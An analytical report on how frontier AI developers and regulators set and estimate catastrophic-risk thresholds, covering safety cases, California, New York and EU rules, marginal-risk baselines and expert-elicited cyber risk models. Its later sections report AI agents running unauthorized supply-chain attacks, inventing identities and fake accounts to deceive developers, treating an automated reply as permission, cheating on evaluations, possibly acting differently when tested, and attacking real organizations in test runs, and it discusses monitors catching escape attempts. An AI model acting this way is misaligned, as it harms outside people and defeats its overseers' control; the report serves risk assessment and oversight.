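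Anthropic disclosed that the risk had risen, both in its comparisons with earlier models and by changing the word it used to describe the risk for Opus 5.5. But readers can't tell whether the risk rose by half or by a factor of ten.

### Safety cases without a passing mark

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending safety documentation to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

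Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains how the review would work. The team in charge of a training run writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in it, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent, to which the first team has to respond. The case goes to either the research lead or a vice president, and to the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

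These rules are useful because a required dissent gives someone a reason to look for mistakes that favor the company, which an analyst who already has the desired answer may not do. But neither Bu's account nor Zvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* mentions a maximum acceptable risk. The guidelines specify who can stop a training run, but apparently not how much risk should make them stop it. Two chief scientists could agree that a safety case implies a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious escape and still make opposite decisions.

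*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that standard risk management sets criteria for acceptable risk before identifying hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise includes an acceptable level of risk in the assessment that a safety case is based on.

That level does not have to become a hard limit. Feakins and colleagues oppose a proposal to turn AI safety cases into fixed standards, because safety cases are meant for a system in which regulators set goals and each developer argues how its system meets them. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues' main complaint about AI safety cases is that in most of them, developers argue only that testers found nothing dangerous before release. They point out that an airplane engine is safe because of decisions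 engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this criticism by starting with training, although developers make many important decisions before then.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It relies on several layers of protection because the Hugging Face attack showed that isolation alone was not enough. The approach resembles the NRC's defense in depth for new reactors, except that the reviewer there is a regulator and not the company building the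 reactor.

A developer can still block a release using a qualitative standard. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because it was more deceptive than Astra and more likely to exceed its authority. OpenAI could decide this by comparing the two models, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Such a comparison is less useful when both models might be too dangerous.

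### Numbers for the harm, words for the likelihood

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

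A court could count the victims, but it would have to interpret "foreseeable and material". A 1-in-100 chance of 10,000 deaths presumably qualifies. Lawyers could argue about whether a 1-in-100,000 chance does, although that probability is a thousand times Russell's yearly limit for extinction.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It does not limit how much catastrophic risk they may create. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to pause at a stated threshold is much easier for the state to enforce than a promise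 to take "appropriate" measures, so the law may discourage companies from being precise.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. As passed in 2025, it forbade large developers to deploy a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban would have set a binding limit in words, much like aviation's "extremely improbable", but without guidance that attaches a number to them. Later amendments removed the ban and adopted much of California's approach, including its use of numbers for harm and words for likelihood. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

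The European Union asks companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Under the code, a provider defines tiers for each serious risk. The tiers must be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The provider may add estimates of risk, or use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. It must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable".

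This comes closer to a safety target than the other laws do. It resembles the NRC's rule for new reactors, under which each applicant proposes its own measure of risk, but the NRC has to approve that measure before it licenses the plant. Under the code, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends its framework to the EU's AI Office. Two providers could choose different tiers for the same danger and both comply.

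Companies can comply with these laws largely by adapting what they already do. In May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses one process for both the catastrophic risks covered by California's law and the systemic risks covered by Europe's (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

### The case against a probability limit

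In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought experts together at the AI Action Summit in Paris to discuss thresholds, including people from AI companies and from the nuclear and aviation industries. The organizers' summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, warns readers to "beware the analogy" with those industries. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, made a similar case that month. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm but calls them "currently challenging to implement".

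Both documents emphasize the lack of data. Frontier models are new and keep changing, and there are few past incidents to estimate failure rates from. The Forum contrasts this with aviation, where it says regulators base their numbers on empirical data and well-understood failure modes.

Some participants in Paris correctly replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986 with very little experience of core melts. But nuclear engineers could measure how often pumps and valves failed, and the NRC did not make the goals a limit for individual plants. The nuclear precedent is therefore a better argument for publishing a number early than for refusing a license because of one. The Forum also makes aviation sound more empirical than it was, since the 10⁻⁹ figure rests partly on an assumption.

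The second argument is that general-purpose models have too many uses to list. An engineer can list what a thrust reverser does, but the same AI model may tutor a student, run a company's servers and answer questions about viruses. Setting a limit only for specified disasters would make the problem smaller, but it would leave out unforeseen ones.

The third and probably strongest argument is that the harm often depends on what people choose to do. The Forum mentions the difficulty of modeling "complex socio-technical interactions". Unlike a worn valve in a reactor, an attacker who finds one route blocked will try another. Anthropic similarly says it expects to meet its standard for chemical and biological weapons but can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". A failure probability that was accurate when a model was released could be wrong a week later if somebody publishes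 a way around the model's safeguards. Aviation has a milder version of this problem, which the FAA handles by not assigning probabilities to mistakes by pilots and mechanics.

Participants in Paris also warned that a number can hide a value judgment. Somebody has to decide that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, even if the figure looks scientific. The warning is fair, but it applies at least as much to words such as "acceptable".

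The Forum concludes that capability thresholds are an effective compromise for now, and sees more promise in risk thresholds if robust methods of estimating risk become available.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, identify the main weakness of this compromise. A capability threshold is supposed to mark the point where risk would become unacceptable without safeguards, so whoever sets it already has some view of how much risk is too much. If a company doesn't state that view, it defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily challenge it. An explicit tolerance would also make it obvious when the company had relaxed its standards. A company can state the level of risk it is aiming for even if it is uncertain about the true risk.

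### Which baseline

Many developers judge their models by marginal risk, but they don't all measure it from the same baseline. Anthropic's policy uses two. A model meets its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons if it could replace scarce experts that a team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. When the company weighs whether to proceed, however, it may consider the risks that other developers' current models "unavoidably" pose. Under Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum describes this type of threshold, the test is whether a model could "uniquely enable" an attack.

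The choice of baseline can matter more than the test result. Suppose a terrorist group would have a 1% chance of success without AI, 1.2% with the best models of 2023, 3% with competitors' current models and 3.2% with a new model.

| Baseline | Chance at the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 2.2 percentage points |
| Best models of 2023 | 1.2% | 2 percentage points |
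| Competitors' current models | 3% | 0.2 percentage points |

A developer that used the last baseline would report a tenth as much added risk as one that used 2023 models as the baseline. If the test is whether the model uniquely enables the attack, the model might not meet it, since the group already had a chance of succeeding.

Each baseline has a sensible purpose. If the group can already get nearly the same help elsewhere, withholding the new model will prevent few attacks. But competitors can make the same argument about one another. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

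Anthropic places some limits on its own use of the marginal-risk argument. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose directors, must approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms. These rules make its use of the argument more visible, which is about as much as one company can do. To stop the baseline from rising, several companies would have to agree on a fixed one, or a government would have to set it.

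### Who marks the work

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many kept discretion over important decisions by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

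The percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights, and the study assessed what companies had written down, not what they did. A company could follow good practices it never mentioned or ignore ones it had promised. Low scores may also be normal in such a new field. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain the median.

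Even the provisions for outside review often depend on the company's judgment. Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed externally if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the published version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the omissions are important. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review and approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's record of changes. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

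Companies can also rewrite their own safety frameworks. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was revising its framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered the old one outdated. OpenAI had good reason to change it, and the immediate changes made controls stricter. But a company could also loosen its controls, and Stelling and colleagues found cases where companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

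David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, doubts that better rules would be enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks AI companies need the culture of nuclear plants and busy airports, with redundant systems to catch people's mistakes. The investigation of Boeing's Starliner, a program that had a numerical limit, also blamed leadership and culture.

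Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds based on how far AI systems exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published in December, the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet specified the threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

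## Whether catastrophic AI risk can be estimated to an order of magnitude

Critics of a probability limit argue that nobody can yet estimate catastrophic risk from AI well enough to apply one. A hard limit requires a more precise estimate than an order-of-magnitude goal, because a small error can put a model on the wrong side of the limit. But even the goal requires an estimate accurate to within about a factor of ten, since with a larger error, a model that seems to meet the goal could pose a hundred times the risk it allows.

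The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 probably estimated the frequency of core melts to within a factor of ten, but its analysts had records of how often pumps and valves failed. Analysts of AI risk have to rely mostly on expert judgment, and experts disagreed widely in the first detailed attempts to estimate that risk.

### From a scenario to a number

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, most of them at SaferAI, the group that scored companies' safety frameworks) splits risk modeling into two parts. Analysts first build scenarios that trace the steps from a hazard, such as a model that can write malware, to a harm, such as a hospital having to turn patients away. They then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do. The paper criticizes most public estimates for covering only what a model can do. A benchmark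 score is an input to a risk model, much as a valve's failure rate is an input to a fault tree.

SaferAI has applied the method to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine scenarios, from amateurs who send phishing emails to state agencies that steal secrets. In each, the expected damage per year is the product of four factors:

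number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The analysts break an attack's chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimate how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has, so they don't have to assume that the steps are independent. They first use police, industry and media data to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. Then they estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability.

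The figures below are invented, but they show how the calculation works for ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then gaining an administrator's privileges | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading to other machines | 50% | 60% |
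| Chance of then encrypting the files | 80% | 90% |
| Chance that the whole attempt succeeds | 6% | 13% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $60 million | $292 million |

None of the separate estimates rises by more than half, but the damage grows almost fivefold. Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose analysts' estimates of the four main factors could each be up to three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the product will be accurate to within a factor of about 3^√4, or 9. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of up to 3⁴, or 81. Estimating the risk to an order of magnitude therefore requires each of the four estimates to be accurate to within about a factor of three, with no shared bias.

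### Nine experts and one kind of attack

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. For each factor at each of five levels of AI ability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. With ten factors, each expert could have to give 50 sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

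The levels of ability came from two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. An expert might have to judge how many more criminals would attempt ransomware if an AI could solve a particular puzzle. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect an AI's ability to solve a puzzle with the number of criminals who would attempt ransomware.

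The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of each step, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain, so Murray and colleagues checked whether the outliers gave wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert apparently ignored the no-AI baseline and gave a figure that was a third of it. Another gave the same answers for every level of AI capability.

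For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they also had human estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When they combined all the factors, the human estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

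The language model also produced a strange result. In two scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk from attackers who used them. The language model had reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which is possible. But it had also given narrower ranges than the baseline, and this can lower an average by itself. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with the mean

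(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline number of attacks is most likely 100 but could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000, with a mean of about 242. Suppose the estimate with AI is most likely 110, with a range of 80 to 150 and a mean of about 112. The most likely number of attacks is 10% higher with AI, but the mean is less than half the baseline mean because the top of the range is 150 instead of 1,000.

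Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards and that defenders don't respond to the new threat, both of which could make the risk look too high. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes it look too low. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and for helping experts see exactly where they disagree, neither of which requires the estimated total to be right.

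Analysts could skip the step-by-step estimate and ask experts directly how much damage they expect. The experts could then allow for things a fixed formula misses, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals until victims improve their defenses. But two experts might picture different attacks, and nobody would know which part of the problem they disagreed about. It would make sense to ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate large differences between them.

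### Three estimates and two averages

When experts disagree by several orders of magnitude, the result depends heavily on how analysts combine their answers. Suppose the limit on the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻³, and three experts estimate it at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². The ordinary, arithmetic mean is

(10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻²) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³

which is over the limit. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is

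(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²)^(1/3) = 10⁻⁴

which is ten times below it. The same three opinions lead to refusal or approval depending on a choice that the law might not even mention.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The lowest becomes 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The highest becomes 10⁻¹ | 3.3 × 10⁻² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The arithmetic mean is right if the three experts are equally likely to be correct, because a one-third chance that the risk is 1 in 100 adds 3.3 × 10⁻³ to the overall estimate by itself. The geometric mean makes sense if all three are estimating the same thing and their errors are random on a logarithmic scale. Experts who differ by a factor of 10,000 probably have different theories of how AI could cause a catastrophe, which favors the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean lets one alarmed expert block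 a model almost single-handedly, but the geometric mean has a worse fault for a safety limit, since a developer could meet any limit by finding one sufficiently optimistic expert.

An order-of-magnitude goal doesn't avoid this problem, because the two averages differ by a factor of 34. Murray and colleagues sample each expert's beliefs equally often, so the mean of their combined distribution is arithmetic. For the human experts, that mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, and a regulator who looked at the median would have seen a much smaller risk.

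### What more experts would not fix

Adding experts would make the average more stable, but it wouldn't supply a missing scenario or correct a mistake the experts all share. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes several other difficulties. General-purpose AI has too many uses for analysts to list, its mistakes can look like correct answers, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Existing methods for cyber risk assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly, so they fit poorly when the AI itself is the attacker.

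Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events affect the probability of others. Analysts can update the network when a test or incident provides new evidence. But the number of probabilities experts must estimate for a step doubles with each yes-or-no condition it depends on, so five conditions require 32 estimates and ten require 1,024. Analysts have to choose between asking experts too many questions and leaving out connections that matter.

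Jackson and colleagues also list validation as an open problem. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check after a few hundred such forecasts whether it rained on about 30% of those days. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked this way, because there won't be hundreds of catastrophes to compare them with. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what that is.

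One framework they describe uses bands of risk instead of exact probabilities. This suits an order-of-magnitude goal because estimates don't need to be precise to a second digit. But it would not have reconciled the three experts' estimates in the example. If each band were ten times as wide as the last, the highest and lowest estimates would be four bands apart.

Another problem is that these models estimate expected damage, which doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophes. Expected damage of $300 million a year could mean 600 attacks that each cost $500,000, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of one that costs $300 billion. A limit on catastrophic risk concerns only the second. Murray and colleagues say their method handles such extremes poorly because people find it hard to judge the probability and size of very rare events. They suggest modeling the extremes separately.

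### Rates that testers can count

Testers can measure some kinds of AI misbehavior without relying on opinion. On September 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

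Measuring a rate like this doesn't take many runs. If a model attacked in 29 of 100 runs, the true rate under those conditions would probably be between 20% and 39%, a range much narrower than an order of magnitude.

OpenAI ran a different test and got the opposite ranking for the two newer models. According to its system card for Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and flagged serious misbehavior about half as often for Astra as for Sol. The counts appear in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the security company Socket.

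| Model | AISI: runs with a completed supply-chain attack | OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 34, or about 1 in 1,600 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 73, or about 1 in 740 tasks |

Astra's rate of unauthorized action was over 450 times as high in AISI's test as in OpenAI's. The two organizations counted different things, so both rates could be correct. OpenAI flagged actions such as using a service's credentials to read private messages or bypassing a safeguard on live software. AISI gave the models a security task that gave them an incentive to attack outsiders. An analyst who needed a single rate for a risk model would have to choose between the two, and the choice would change both the size of the estimate and which model looked safer.

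### From a test run to a year

AISI's 29.2% rate clearly applies only to situations like the one it tested. If a developer's agents performed a million tasks a day and 29.2% of them led to a supply-chain attack, there would be 292,000 attacks a day, and people would have noticed.

OpenAI's rate comes from something closer to ordinary work. At 34 flags per 54,218 tasks, a million tasks a day would produce about 229,000 flagged actions a year. Nearly all would fall far short of a catastrophe. To keep the yearly chance of one below 10⁻⁴, the average probability that a flagged action leads to catastrophe would have to be below

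10⁻⁴ ÷ 229,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

Even an analyst who can measure the rate of misbehavior quite well must show that the probability of a flagged action causing a catastrophe is about as small as aviation's one in a billion. By the 3/T bound, showing this from experience would take about seven billion flagged actions without a catastrophe.

The measured part is also less reliable than it looks, because test conditions can change the rate. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks to see what Astra would do without them. When AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify that only local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval.

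In an earlier AISI exercise, which tested seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs, some agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. OpenAI explains that AISI had enabled live internet access without telling the agents exactly how they could use it. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior, and that misconfigurations had led some agents to conclude wrongly that the task had no permitted solution. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. He also noted that one model, Claude Mythos 5, was responsible for most of the reported incidents. An incident rate averaged over all 122 runs would therefore have been too low for that model and too high for most of the others.

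Copies of the same model can fail at the same time, and a catastrophe may well depend on many of them acting together. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going out of bounds in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more do so in the same hour is about one in ten million. If whatever sets off one copy sets off all of them, the chance that all 1,000 do so at once is 1 in 1,000. Testing copies one at a time can't distinguish these cases, because the rate per copy is the same in both.

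The rate also changes when people try to cause harm. A test that samples ordinary tasks measures how often a model misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. An attacker who finds a request that works one time in 10,000 can repeat it 10,000 times or share it with others.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results for Astra, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its system card. The direction of the resulting error is unclear. A model that detects a test might follow the rules more carefully, but one that treats the targets as fictional might attack them more readily. An analyst could use a margin of safety to correct for an error of known direction, but would have to guess the direction of this one.

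Estimates based on one model may be out of date by the time they are finished, because a new model may have been released. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. An estimate of the success rate based on Sol would have been close to zero, but a few months later the correct figure for that network was close to one.

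Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company, since nobody was watching the network and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization. But the agency also advised organizations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. By that standard, the SaferAI estimates of December 2025 went out of date in about a year. An aircraft manufacturer's safety assessment can remain useful for decades because the airplane changes slowly and the laws of aerodynamics don't change.

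### Bounding one step at a time

Analysts can put an upper bound on a risk without estimating every step precisely if they can show that one necessary step is very unlikely. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), examined a single probability of success in a cyberattack, which was 25% without a language model. Experts thought a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They disagreed widely, but this could not change the result much, because a probability of 25% can at most quadruple.

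In the invented ransomware example, an analyst could assume that AI makes every step certain to succeed. The chance of success would then rise from 6% to 100%, an increase of about 17 times. This upper bound is crude, but calculating it requires no expert judgment about AI. The method works much less well for catastrophes. If a terrorist group has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making a biological weapon without AI, assuming certain success would raise the estimated risk by a factor of 100,000 and rule out nearly every model.

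Bounding the failure rate of safeguards is more promising. If a developer's monitoring system catches 3,000 out of 3,000 realistic escape attempts, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The developer could then claim a thousandfold reduction in risk at that step, whatever the risk at the other steps. The claim would hold only as long as future attempts resemble those in the test, so testers would have to repeat the test with each new model and give skilled people time to look for ways around the monitor. Two such safeguards would reduce the risk a millionfold only if they failed independently, which is as hard to show for AI monitors as it was for software versions.

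### Learning from incidents

Regulators can also estimate risk from near misses. Several had occurred by late September 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, intrusions by Claude models into three organizations during misconfigured tests, and a break-in by an OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare statistics portal. If a regulator recorded 20 such incidents in a year and judged that each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, the estimated risk would be about 2% a year. Experts would have to estimate only the 1-in-1,000 chance, since the incidents can be counted.

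People might argue a great deal about the chance that a single incident becomes a catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, then 20 incidents a year imply a yearly risk of 0.02%. Counting incidents is useful even when this estimate is unreliable, because a rise from 20 to 60 would be a warning whatever the right figure is. The count has to be honest, so companies would need a duty to report incidents. Regulators would also have to allow for growth in the number of agents, since three times as many incidents from ten times as many agents would mean that agents had become safer on average.

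AISI concluded from its work on Astra that information about past incidents is valuable for assessing new models. But it said that detecting failures not seen in any earlier model is an "urgent and open technical question". A new kind of failure might give no warning, unlike the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters, which NASA had plenty of warning about.

### Limits on measurable stand-ins

A regulator could set a hard limit on something testers can count, such as the rate of unauthorized actions in a standard simulated test. Nuclear regulators use core damage frequency in a similar way, but they derived their benchmark from the health objectives. Nobody can yet derive a limit on unauthorized actions in a test from a limit on catastrophe, so the limit for AI would be a policy choice.

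The choice of test would matter as much as the choice of limit. Astra would pass and Sol would fail if the limit were 50 flags in OpenAI's simulation, but the results would be reversed if the limit were attacks in 10% of AISI's runs. A model should probably have to pass both tests, along with others the developer has not seen, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer elsewhere. Models can also cheat, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

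These problems are easier to handle than estimating the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Laboratories that disagree about a rate can repeat the test, and outsiders can inspect the transcripts. No experiment can settle a disagreement between experts over whether the yearly risk of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻².

For the worst outcomes, Touzet and colleagues would add requirements that do not depend on probability. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. They think AI needs both, but acknowledge that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about how a model will behave, because its internal structure comes from training rather than part-by-part design. They therefore want more research on provably safe AI systems. Developers can already apply some firm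 rules to a model's surroundings. For example, a rule against connecting agents to the live internet during cyberattack tests would have removed the route to real targets in AISI's earlier exercise, without anyone having to estimate how often the agents would use it.
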